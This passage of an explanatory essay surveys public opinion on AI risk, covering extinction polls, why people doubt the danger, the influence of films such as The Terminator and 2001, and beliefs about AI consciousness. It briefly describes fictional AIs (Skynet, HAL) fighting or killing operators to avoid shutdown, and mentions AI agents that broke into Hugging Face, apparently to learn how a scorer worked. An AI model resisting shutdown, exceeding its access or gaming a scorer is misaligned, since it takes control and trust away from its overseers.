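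American polls from April and May 2023 show how much people's answers depend on the question, because the polls were too close together for opinion to have changed much. In the table, the figure on civilization comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll, described in Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). YouGov asked about the end of the human race without a time limit, and Rethink Priorities asked the questions about 10 years, 50 years and the single most likely cause.

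| What people said | Share |
| --- | --- |
| AI could threaten civilization | 61% |
| They were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race | 46% |
| AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, at no stated date | 44% |
| AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | 22% |
| AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years | 9% |
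| AI was the single most likely cause of extinction | 4% |

The 61% and 4% figures come from different questions, so an advocate could honestly quote the first and a sceptic the second. A person who thinks that AI could threaten civilization, but that nuclear war is more likely to wipe us out, would belong in the first row of the table but not the last.

Small additions to a survey question can change what people are agreeing to. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects developers to provide those safeguards can still agree with this statement. How a question describes AI may matter as well. In early 2023, Monmouth University's pollsters described it as computers that can "think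 for themselves", and only 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. In a Rethink Priorities poll a few months later, 48% did. Rethink Priorities suspects that Monmouth's description made people imagine something hostile, but it cannot be sure because the two polls also offered different answer options.

Loaded wording seems to affect answers a good deal less than the choice between a list and a blank space, or between one cause and three. YouGov's first poll of April 2023 asked about AI and extinction just after a question that quoted fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". After critics complained, YouGov dropped that lead-in from the second poll, added the other eight causes and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. The share who were concerned stayed at 46%. YouGov also randomly assigned people to one of three questions about a six-month pause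 in some AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the fears quoted, and 60% with the fears and a reply from critics.

### Why some people reject the idea

We know more about why people doubt that AI will end humanity than about how believers expect it to happen. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It then asked another 1,101 people, recruited online, to explain their answers. Its paper *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the comments of the 342 who disagreed. It leaves out the comments of those who agreed, because many just repeated that AI was a risk.

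The percentages in this table are shares of those 342 people, who are not a representative sample of the population. A comment could fall under several headings. The numbers of people are calculated from the percentages.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | about 123 |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | about 80 |
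| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | about 74 |
| AI will stay under our control | 8.8% | about 30 |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | about 30 |
| AI is not sentient, intelligent or independent enough | 5.0% | about 17 |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | about 10 |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | 2 |

The most common objection was to the comparison with nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Others said that climate change would end humanity first. People at or below the median age of about 30 gave this kind of answer more often than older people (43.3% against 27.8%), though this finding was exploratory and the researchers want to see it confirmed in a larger sample. Many of these people objected to the comparison without denying that AI is dangerous, and they might have agreed with a differently worded statement. So not everyone who rejected the statement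 thinks AI is safe.

Some people who said AI would not cause extinction had other fears. One thought governments using AI on their own people were a much greater danger. Another called AI "a tool that can be used for harm". Their views are similar to those of the 52% in Quinnipiac's poll who worry more about misuse.

The people who wrote "not yet" often treated the weakness of current AI as reason enough to ignore the problem. One complained that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take down a text message. Another remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that we were still here 39 years later. Rethink Priorities found this reasoning striking, since a future danger may still need preparation now. Perhaps these people also assumed there would be time to respond later, but few said so. They answered in 2023, and someone who doubted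 the danger because of Siri's mistakes might answer differently after this summer.

Only about 47 comments, or 4% of everyone surveyed, mentioned human control or AI's lack of a mind. "AI will always rely on humans," one person wrote. Another did not think AI could have consciousness, and a third could not see why someone couldn't just shut the computer off. More people may hold these beliefs than mentioned them. People wrote only a sentence or two and gave whatever reason came to mind first. The coders recorded only what a comment said, so they would not have counted a person who took human control for granted. The analysis also left out everyone who agreed with the statement, some of whom may believe that AI must become conscious to be dangerous and that it will.

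Prompting probably makes a large difference here, as it does for extinction. About a third of Field's experts agreed with a written statement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. They were different people answering a different question, so the gap between their answers and the 8.8% here does not measure the effect of prompting. But if that many experts agree with the idea when they see it written down, more than a few members of the public probably would too.

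Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not know why they hold an opinion. They may reject the statement because it sounds absurd and then look for a reason. In that case, rebutting that reason would not change their minds. A person may also have several objections and write down only one.

A newer reason for doubt, not on the 2023 list, is distrust of the people giving the warnings. In this September's Public First poll, 26% of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction are marketing their products by making them seem more powerful, while about half thought the leaders meant it. People who suspect marketing may still believe there is a danger, since a company can exaggerate one that exists, but their suspicion gives them a reason to discount warnings from those who know the systems best.

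### Agreeing with statements that conflict

One poll suggests that many people hold contradictory beliefs about AI. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 US adults for Yahoo how likely they thought various outcomes were, and Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) lists the results. In the poll, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that "humans won't be able to control it anymore". If the same people rated both statements, at least 24% of them called both likely, because the two figures add up to 124%.

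Perhaps these people have incoherent mental models. One question might lead them to think of AI as a program that can never outgrow its programmers, and another might lead them to think of it as a runaway superior mind. Kempton found something like this with thermostats, where people used parts of one theory alongside parts of another. If people do hold both views of AI, someone who explains AI risk to the public has to address both, because correcting one might leave the other unchanged.

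A simpler possibility is that some people agree with whatever statement they see. Survey researchers have long known that respondents do this, especially on subjects they have not thought much about. The Yahoo results look suspiciously even, with between 53% and 64% of respondents rating each of five very different futures as likely. Besides the two above, 64% thought it likely that AI would be able to perform any intellectual task a human can, 60% that it would help to cure cancer and stop climate change, and 53% that it would destroy humanity.

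Comparison with an earlier poll supports this reading. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people, and 67% said at least moderately likely. Two and a half years later, 61% thought it likely that AI never would. Opinion may have shifted, but a loss of confidence in AI's abilities would be surprising, since AI improved rapidly over that period.

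A habit of agreeing can't explain all the results, because people reject some statements about AI. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that it would be wrong to create AI whatever the benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 70% thought nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 25% thought the same of aliens. One in ten was concerned about all nine causes in the poll. Some of those people may have agreed with everything, but they are too few to account for the 24% in the Yahoo poll, unless people agree more readily with statements about AI than with those about aliens.

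The answers may also conflict less than they seem to. A person who has no idea whether AI will overtake us might call it somewhat likely that it will and somewhat likely that it won't. Only people who were confident in both statements would be contradicting themselves, and we can't tell how many there were because Android Central reports only the combined share for "somewhat" and "very" likely.

Other combinations make sense once someone explains them. Jerry Hildenbrand, who wrote the Android Central article, insists that "machinery is not intelligent" and that programmers do all the thinking. He also says he would have answered mostly as the majority did. He thinks AI could lead humanity towards extinction because scammers, thieves and people with an agenda will use it on a public that believes whatever it reads. Specialists would dispute his account of how AI systems learn, but his beliefs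 that AI will never surpass us and that it might destroy us are consistent, because he thinks the danger comes from the people who use it.

Uncertainty and the habit of agreeing probably explain more of the Yahoo result than sincere contradictions do. A pollster could test this by asking half of a sample whether AI will surpass human intelligence and the other half whether it never will, much as YouGov varied its question about a pause. If most people in each half said "likely", we would learn more about how Americans answer surveys than about what they believe. To find out whether anyone sincerely holds both beliefs, an interviewer would need to point out the conflict and ask what the person meant.

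## Killer robots and the influence of film

Polls show how many people fear AI, but few record what those people picture. Much of it seems to come from films. In *The Terminator* (1984) and its first sequel, a computer network called Skynet runs America's defences and becomes self-aware. When its operators try to shut it down, it starts a nuclear war. Its machines, some of which look human, then hunt the survivors.

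This story has a humanoid body, an awakening, hatred of people and open war. Many films about dangerous AI lack at least one of these. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) sorts malicious machines in film into bodiless minds, humanlike robots and robot soldiers. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a bodiless mind that calmly kills most of its crew. Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina*, has no army and wants to escape from the man who built her. Robots can also be heroes, as in the second Terminator film, where one protects a boy from another. A researcher who asks how much science fiction someone watches is combining all these portrayals in one measure.

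### Who brings up the Terminator

Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who feared for his job, also mentioned a film "where the robots came back and killed everybody" in the Associated Press report that Boston 25 News carried. "People relate to that," he said. He said he didn't know where AI would end up, but did not say that he expected the film's events to happen.

Students in Budapest used films in a similar way. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science or engineering or worked in IT. Half of the interviews took place in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very negative future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and then a very positive one. They asked separately what the student actually expected.

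Many of the students drew their first image of a bad future from *The Terminator*. Others named *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*. About a third of the students used a title as shorthand and assumed the interviewer would know the rest. One woman simply answered, "Like the Matrix!" Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction, so at least a few of those who used this shorthand were not fans. One young man described a civil war between humans and robots, followed by a robot dictatorship, and said it was "probably some kind of movie reference", though he did not know which movie.

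Most of the students did not treat these stories as forecasts, but they thought milder versions of the same problems could be real. Vicsek and Pinter cite earlier UK focus groups on new technologies, in which people also used fiction more as an illustration than as a source of facts. The students imagined good futures in much less detail. They hoped for better healthcare and education but struggled to describe a world that had them, and few films came to mind. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an imagination gap.

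The interviewers had asked for a very negative future, which naturally brings to mind films about the end of the world. A more neutral question produces far fewer mentions of the Terminator. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a March 2020 survey in which a representative sample of 1,936 American adults said what first came to mind when they thought about AI. The table shows how many people gave some of the answers. One answer could count under several headings.

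| First thought about AI | People | Share of sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robots | 554 | 29% |
| Any science fiction portrayal | 203 | about 11% |
| AI taking over or ending the world | 56 | 3% |
| *The Terminator* or Skynet | 35 | 2% |
| *I, Robot* or its star, Will Smith | 15 | 1% |
| HAL or *2001* | 10 | 1% |

The answer "robots" is the hardest of these to interpret, because most respondents wrote only a word or a short phrase, and "robots" could mean a Terminator or a robot vacuum cleaner. But if films dominated everyday thinking about AI, more than one person in fifty would probably have named the most famous example. The survey is also six years old, and people who now use a chatbot every day may think of chatbots first.

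The interviews and the survey suggest that most people know the picture of AI from films and can describe it on request, but it isn't usually what "AI" means to them. They bring it up when somebody asks about disaster. Elsey and Moss found a similar effect of wording, since far more people chose AI from a list of threats to humanity than thought of it themselves.

### Why viewing habits cannot settle the question

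The communication researcher George Gerbner developed cultivation theory in the 1970s. It holds that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to believe that the real world resembles what they see on screen. Later researchers applied the theory to single genres. By that reasoning, regular viewers of science fiction would come to expect technology to behave as it does in those stories.

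Researchers usually test whether films shape views of AI by asking people what they watch and what they believe, then checking whether the two are correlated. A correlation is hard to interpret because people choose what they watch. If fans of *The Terminator* feared AI more than other people, the film might have frightened them, or they might have enjoyed it because they already found machines sinister. Someone who loves gadgets may watch the same film for the gadgets. Age, sex or education could also affect both viewing and beliefs. Researchers can adjust for the traits they have measured, but they rarely measure a taste for gloomy stories.

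Surveying the same people twice helps a little. In September 2020, Brewer and colleagues returned to 1,205 of the people they had first surveyed in March. Both surveys measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about developing AI, funding research on it and banning it altogether. This let them check whether people who watched more science fiction in March had changed their minds by September. The analysis took the March answers into account because they would reflect any existing difference in taste.

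Watching science fiction did not predict support for AI in March or a change in support by September. In their first thoughts about AI, frequent viewers were more likely to mention science fiction but no more likely to describe AI as dangerous or out of control. Technology news had a clearer link with attitudes. People who followed it nearly every day became more favourable to AI than people who rarely did, by about 0.3 points.

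Science fiction did matter in combination with other habits, but its effects went in opposite directions. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the model predicted a score of 2.89 for regular viewers of science fiction and 2.30 for people who didn't watch it. But among science fiction fans, it predicted 1.77 for those who often talked about technology and 2.65 for those who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the mostly positive news made the frightening films look exaggerated, while friends who talked about films probably focused on the frightening ones. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results. The three combinations in the model also explained less than one extra percentage point of the differences between people's scores, so they deserve little weight.

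A later survey linked watching science fiction to both support for AI art and worry about it. For *Artists or art thieves?* (2024), Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues asked 1,035 Americans in December 2022 about programs that generate images. People who watched the most science fiction supported AI art more than those who seldom watched it, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. They also tended to believe more strongly that the programs would take artists' jobs and steal their styles, by about 0.2 points. Perhaps science fiction teaches people to expect both helpful and murderous machines, since it shows both. It is just as likely that people interested in technology watch more science fiction and have stronger opinions about AI, both good and bad. The researchers caution against reading these links as cause and effect.

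These results are only weak evidence against the idea that films shape beliefs about how AI could become dangerous, because the surveys did not measure those beliefs. Someone could conclude from *The Terminator* that a machine becomes dangerous once it is conscious, and still support public funding for AI research.

### Experiments with films, images and labels

An experiment avoids the problem of taste because the researcher decides at random who sees what. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran an experiment on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using films to scare people. Young and Carpenter published the study in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018 and summarised it for Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public.

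Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of several popular films and television series they had seen, including some about killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered afterwards. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made a difference.

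Neither the name nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had found earlier that support for a campaign against the weapons was the same whether or not the question used the words "killer robots". She concluded that the weapons themselves frighten people, whatever they are called. When Young and Carpenter let people explain their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction.

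The exception was a small group of devoted fans. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and those among them who had just answered questions about the films were more opposed still. The first result could be a matter of taste. The second is better evidence because the reminder was randomly assigned, but subgroup analyses sometimes find effects by chance. The survey on AI art offers a little support. Brewer, Cuddy and their colleagues showed some respondents a tweet from an artist who was "extremely concerned" about image generators, and the tweet reduced support for AI art more among people who watched more science fiction. A warning may have more effect on someone who already knows many stories like it.

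Young and Carpenter infer that fiction about killer robots has no significant effect on the general population. Their experiment can't show this, because it tested only the effect of reminding people of killer robots, and most of the people who weren't reminded had probably seen the films too. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of public opinion in eight countries, cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. If those films had changed how nearly everyone thinks about intelligent machines, the two halves of Young and Carpenter's sample would still have given similar answers. Their result is much stronger evidence on the narrower question of whether campaigners frighten people by saying "killer robots".

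To measure the effect of a film, researchers need to show it to people who haven't seen it. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues did this with a film about a friendly robot. They randomly assigned 29 students to watch *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him, and 27 to watch *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a comedy with no robots about a man who claims to be building a time machine. They excluded anyone who already knew either film. Straight after the screening, and again about two weeks later, the students rated on five-point scales how clear an idea they had of humanlike care robots, how well such robots fitted their own principles, and how willing they would be to use one.

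| Robot film compared with control film | Straight after | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How clear an idea they had of care robots | +1.00 | +0.97 |
| How willing they were to use one | +0.16 (not significant) | +0.12 (not significant) |

The film gave people a clearer idea of what a care robot might do, and the effect had hardly faded after two weeks. It did not make them measurably more willing to use one, and chance could easily have produced the small difference (p = 0.54 straight after the film and 0.65 later). But with only 56 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

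Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect route, which can give readers a different impression. Students with a clearer idea of care robots tended to feel that the robots fitted their principles, and students who felt that way were more willing to use one. This chain was statistically significant both times. But only the choice of film was random, so the later links in the chain are correlations like those in the surveys. If the film did make some students keener on robots by this route, something else about it must have put others off, and Appel and colleagues concede that a clearer idea of a new technology can also provoke aversion.

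The effect on clarity is the most relevant one to beliefs about catastrophe. The students reported how clear their idea was, but nobody checked whether it was correct. A film with a murderous robot might give people an equally clear and lasting idea of how AI becomes dangerous, even if that idea were wrong. Appel and colleagues did not test this, and they acknowledge that a film about a dangerous technology might have turned people against robots.

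Brewer and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment that comes closest to a test with frightening material, though it used still pictures. People saw either menacing images, including Skynet and the Marvel villain Ultron, or harmless helper robots. The accompanying text presented AI either as social progress or as a danger that could get out of control. Support for AI was lowest among people who saw the menacing images with the warning, and highest among those who saw the helper robots with the optimistic text. Pictures from films can therefore strengthen a message that agrees with them, at least for a few minutes. Autonomous weapons may have been a harder case for Young and Carpenter, because a machine that decides whom to kill sounds alarming even without films.

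### What people say has influenced them

Researchers can also ask people whether films have affected them. In December 2022 and January 2023, Bode and colleagues surveyed about 510 adults in each of four countries (France, India, Japan and the United States) through YouGov. They described four kinds of story about AI in war and asked which had influenced people's thinking most. In one, the uprising, a malevolent superintelligence overthrows its creators. Another, dominance, is about smarter weapons that can both attack and protect people.

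Dominance came first in all four countries. The uprising came second everywhere except Japan, where 34% said that none of the stories had influenced them, compared with 9% in India. When people could write their own answers, many worried about malfunctions or about people with bad intentions using AI. Bode and colleagues conclude that the Terminator "might be less influential than widely assumed". The worry about bad intentions resembles the majority view in this autumn's Quinnipiac poll. More than a quarter of the Indian respondents named films or other works of popular culture, often Indian ones such as *Robot*, *2.0* and *Ra.One*, and some Japanese respondents mentioned anime.

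In India, 57% of respondents said popular culture had influenced their thinking on whether to regulate such weapons, as did 51% in the United States and 39% in France. In Japan, 51% were unsure. When asked how it had influenced them, between 42% (in the United States) and 76% (in Japan) answered "I don't know". People often can't tell where an opinion came from, so these answers are poor evidence for or against influence. Someone may blame a film for a fear that has another source, or may have forgotten the film that started it. Bode and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

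Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal reviewed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, mostly in English. They found four hopes and four fears about AI, and paired each hope with a fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
| --- | --- |
| Immortality: AI gives people longer and healthier lives | Inhumanity: people outlive their bodies but lose their humanity |
| Ease: AI does the work | Obsolescence: people with nothing to do lose their sense of purpose |
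| Gratification: AI offers friendship or romance | Alienation: people stop spending time with each other |
| Dominance: AI protects or spreads a favoured way of life | Uprising: AI escapes human control and sets out to destroy humanity |

Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan then asked a nationally representative sample of the British public how they felt about each of the eight hopes and fears. According to *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, a strong majority of the eight caused more concern than excitement. Only four are fears, so at least one of the hopes must have worried people more than it excited them.

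The British survey measured how people felt about the stories, but it can't show whether the stories caused those feelings. Its wording was also milder than the films. In the item on the uprising, AI only "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", with no mention of robots or hatred. A specialist who worries about loss of control could have expressed concern about this item without having *The Terminator* in mind.

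### The dispute over the Terminator comparison

Many people who write about AI risk dislike the comparison with *The Terminator* because the film attributes the danger to robot bodies and hatred, while specialists attribute it to an AI's goals and competence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had no bodies, and most of them seem to have been trying to find out how a scorer worked. Someone watching for an angry robot would have noticed nothing unusual. The film's war is also obvious once it starts, whereas specialists worry about systems that seem to work well until they have enough access to do serious damage.

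Other scholars object that talk of superintelligence is itself a distraction. In Bode and colleagues' summary, stories about all-powerful machines draw attention away from the ordinary ways people already use AI, and leave out the companies and officials who decide to build it. The second Terminator film is a partial exception, since much of its plot concerns the engineer whose work leads to Skynet. The objection also applies to much of what specialists write about misalignment, so people who accept it will not be satisfied by a more accurate story about a runaway AI.

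Defenders of the comparison can point to Skynet's reasons for attacking. A soldier in the first film says it came to see all people as a threat, and in the second film it attacks when its operators try to turn it off. This self-protection is close to an instrumental subgoal. The story also has some of the eight factors in the worked example for AI catastrophe: a very capable system, access to nuclear weapons and a failed attempt at correction. Viewers may add Skynet's hatred themselves, or remember it from the robots, since a system could do everything Skynet does without hating anyone.

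Skynet differs from the AI that specialists describe in why it tries to survive. The films explain very little about what Skynet was trying to achieve before it became self-aware, so it seems to want survival for its own sake. In the specialists' account, survival is only a means to some other task, which may be a dull one. A viewer who learned about AI from Skynet could understand why an AI system might fight its operators and still see no danger in one that manages a company's accounts. HAL is a better example of what the specialists describe. It kills after learning that two astronauts plan to disconnect it, and it explains that the mission is too important for them to put at risk.

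The other argument for the film is that it helps people imagine loss of control. People find it hard to worry about something they cannot picture. The students in Budapest, who had no technical training, could easily describe a world under machine rule. Vicsek and Pinter see this as a problem, because the students had nothing equally vivid to hope for, but it also gives anyone explaining loss of control a familiar picture to start from. A few of the people surveyed by Bode and colleagues described learning from fiction in this way. One French respondent said that the Swedish series *Real Humans* had shown them the difficulties of inventing a new intelligence and the need for laws to control abuses by AI and by people. Menadue (2017), in *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact*, similarly defends the Terminator as a help to public debate, although his subject is autonomous weapons.

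Researchers have tested only parts of this dispute. Tests have given little support to the claim that the words "killer robots" frighten people into opposing autonomous weapons. One small experiment with a friendly robot gives some support to the claim that a film can leave a lasting picture of a technology. There is also a little evidence on whether films lead people to dismiss the danger as fantasy. In the Rethink Priorities study, very few of those who rejected the statement on extinction gave science fiction as their reason.

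None of these studies tested the central claim, that people who picture the Terminator understand misalignment less well. They measured support for AI, opposition to weapons or willingness to use a robot, and someone could score high or low on any of these whether or not they picture the Terminator. Interpreting the films can't test the claim either, because viewers may take away something quite different from what a critic finds in the plot.

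Researchers could use Appel and colleagues' design to test the influence of film. They could randomly assign people to watch *The Terminator*, *2001* or a film without any AI, ask them right afterwards and again two weeks later how AI could do great harm, and code their open-ended answers against an expert model. If the people assigned to *The Terminator* mentioned robots and hatred more often, and access or instrumental subgoals less often, the critics would have a good case. It would be hard to find people who don't already know the story. Even the student in Budapest, who couldn't name the film, could describe its war between humans and robots in some detail.

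## The belief that AI must be conscious or hostile to be dangerous

In *The Terminator*, Skynet becomes self-aware and almost immediately tries to kill everyone. The story combines four separate claims about an AI system: that it is conscious, has goals, hates us and is dangerous. A newborn baby is conscious but no danger to anyone. A chess program has a goal and will take your queen without feeling anything about you. Someone who hates you may be unable to hurt you. A lorry with no brakes can kill you even though it has no goals.

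The specialists' account of misalignment doesn't require AI to be conscious or hateful. Someone who thinks AI must be conscious or hostile to be dangerous may feel safe whenever it seems to be neither.

"Hostile" can describe either an aim or a feeling, and presumably only a conscious thing could have the feeling. A computer worm written to wreck hospital records is hostile in its aim, though nobody thinks it feels angry.

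### Planning and feeling

In their research on mind perception, the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found that people judge a mind partly by how well it can plan and act, which the psychologists call agency, and partly by how much it can feel, which they call experience. According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people in the original work placed a social robot between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child for agency, and about level with a dead person for experience.

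On this account, misalignment requires agency but not experience. Experience matters more to the moral question of whether people could wrong the system by how they treat it.

People generally grant AI systems more agency, such as the ability to plan, than experience, such as the ability to feel. In one study, people rated ChatGPT higher on agency than on experience, and both ratings rose after they saw its answers to three short prompts. So most people can imagine a machine that plans better than it feels, which is the combination specialists worry about, but they may not imagine it planning very well. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* describes another study in which people thought every AI they were asked about, including two humanlike robots, had less agency than a frog.

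### How many people think AI is conscious

Surveys give very different answers to this, from about one person in ten to two in three. The Sentience Institute, a research group, has run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of Americans since 2021. It defines sentience as the capacity for experiences such as pain and pleasure. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 2021 and 2023. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares two groups that the institute asked the same questions in late 2024. One was 1,099 adults from Ipsos and other survey panels, who closely matched the census, and the other was 1,510 adults from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research.

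*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers. The survey asked about "subjective experience", defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling.

Two more figures come from other sources. In a 2024 study, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked Americans to what extent they thought ChatGPT was conscious. *Identifying Features That Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-Based AI* (Kang, Yun and colleagues, 2025) is one of many works that cite their figure of 67%. Lucius Caviola, a social scientist at the University of Cambridge, gave a much lower figure in a podcast interview, PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?* The table paraphrases the questions.

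| Source | Question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthis and colleagues, 2023 | Is any AI sentient now? | 19% yes, 39% not sure |
| Pauketat and colleagues, 2024 (Ipsos) | Is any AI sentient now? | 17% yes, 38% not sure |
| Pauketat and colleagues, 2024 (Prolific) | Is any AI sentient now? | 11% yes, 25% not sure |
| Pauketat and colleagues, 2024 (Ipsos) | Is sentient AI possible? | 35% yes, 40% not sure |
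| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | How likely is it that AI has subjective experience now? | Median answer 5% |
| Colombatto and Fleming, 2024 | How conscious is ChatGPT, on a scale? | 67% said at least a little |
| Caviola, in the PRISM interview | Is AI consciousness possible in principle? | About 23% yes |

The 67% stands out mainly because of the scale. Caviola does not doubt the data, but he points out that on a scale from 0 to 100, someone who is even slightly unsure will choose a number just above 0 and so count as attributing some consciousness to ChatGPT. In the Korean study by Kang and colleagues, for example, 123 people rated how likely it was that the chatbot Claude 3 Opus had subjective consciousness on a five-point scale. Only 9% chose the lowest point, so one could report that 91% thought it might be conscious, but only 15% chose the highest point.

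In the American survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI is already conscious was 5%, so at least half of those who answered put it at 5% or more. A journalist could honestly report this result as either most Americans thinking AI may already be conscious or the typical American thinking it very unlikely.

Caviola and Ali Ladak asked a representative sample of more than 1,000 Americans to rate how far various beings have real feelings. By Caviola's account, humans scored close to 100, an ant about 45 and ChatGPT perhaps 10. Participants also imagined Emma, a colleague in the year 2100 who seems warm and a little shy on a video call and then turns out to be an AI. Emma scored barely more than ChatGPT. In other versions, the researchers added that all experts agree she is conscious, that she is an exact digital copy of a human brain, and that she has a lifelike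 body. Even with all three details, she scored only as high as the ant. Caviola warns that answers varied widely, and that people who actually worked with an Emma for a year might think differently.

The choice of sample matters less, but it still changed the figure from 17% to 11% within a single survey. The Prolific group was more familiar with AI and more willing to give a definite "no". It is harder to explain the gap between 35% and 23% on the two questions about what is possible. Perhaps "conscious" sounds more demanding than "sentient".

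Together, the surveys suggest that most Americans do not think today's AI is conscious, although many are unsure. AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of conscious AI was 1% for 2024 and 70% for the end of the century, close to the public's 5% and 60%. If people thought only a conscious AI could be dangerous, most of them would have little reason to fear today's systems.

### Whether people think danger requires consciousness

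Dreksler and colleagues did not ask whether AI must be conscious to be dangerous, but they asked a similar question, whether AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it. Among the public, 59% agreed and 14% disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. Many people evidently find the idea of conscious AI threatening, but someone can fear a conscious AI most and still fear an unconscious one.

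Some of those who agreed may have been thinking about ability. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Among researchers, no task on the list had a majority who thought so. People who believe that only a conscious machine could do such difficult work will naturally take consciousness as a sign of great capability, which worries specialists too.

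Calum Chace, one of the hosts of the PRISM podcast, often asks audiences at his talks whether they would want the first superintelligence to be conscious or a "zombie", a system that thinks but has no inner experience. Almost everyone says not to make it conscious, "because that's the Terminator". This is an anecdote about people who chose to attend a talk on AI, and they too were asked to compare a conscious AI with an unconscious one.

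Opinion on bans also weakly suggests that people link AI's danger to sentience. In a 2023 AIMS supplement, the Sentience Institute found that 70% of Americans supported a global ban on developing sentience in AI, while 63% supported a ban on general AI smarter than humans. Someone who understood the specialists' account would probably give the second ban priority. But 71% also wanted to ban AI-enhanced humans and 72% robot-human hybrids, so many people may simply dislike strange new beings. The institute suggests that people may want to protect what they regard as distinctively human. Others may want a ban for the sake of the machines, which could suffer if they were sentient.

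*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 2,702 participants in total, on what makes people feel threatened by AI. Everyone read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and looks things up. In the first experiment, some participants read that Corion acts completely independently. When a cool breeze lowered the temperature of the room, it switched itself on and stopped its calculations to read about wind and heat. Others read that Corion could do nothing until somebody turned it on. In the second experiment, participants read that Corion either felt intense pleasure at the breeze or felt nothing. Participants then rated how much they agreed with statements such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people".

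On a seven-point scale, agreement was about 0.5 points higher among people who read about an independent Corion than among those who read about a passive one. Describing Corion as having feelings made a difference of about the same size. The last two experiments combined the descriptions, so some people read about a Corion that was independent but could not feel. Across all four experiments, independence raised the sense of threat more than feelings did, and the effect of feelings was inconsistent. A few sentences about a machine that changes its own goals were enough to make these people more wary of AI, even if they were not told it was conscious.

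The experiments also show that readers have trouble separating an AI's ability to plan from its ability to feel. On scales from 0 to 100, people who read that Corion had feelings rated its autonomy about 37 points higher than people who read that it had none, though the text about feelings did not describe it as independent. People who read that it was independent rated its capacity to feel about 30 points higher. So readers who became more wary of AI after reading that Corion had feelings may have been reacting to the independence they inferred, and any who became more wary after reading that it was independent may have been reacting to the feelings they inferred. Every reader also learned that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. Readers could easily imagine that a Corion with feelings resented this, so the text about feelings may also have hinted at a motive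 for revenge.

An earlier pilot study by the same team suggests why the two go together. Pauketat and colleagues asked 100 Americans to rank the capacities they associated with sentience. Feelings such as pain and pleasure were prominent, but people also included free will, self-awareness and human-like intelligence. A person who says AI would have to become sentient before it could threaten us may therefore mean it would have to become clever and start making its own decisions. That is close to what specialists think, so an interviewer would have to ask what the person meant by "sentient" before marking the answer wrong.

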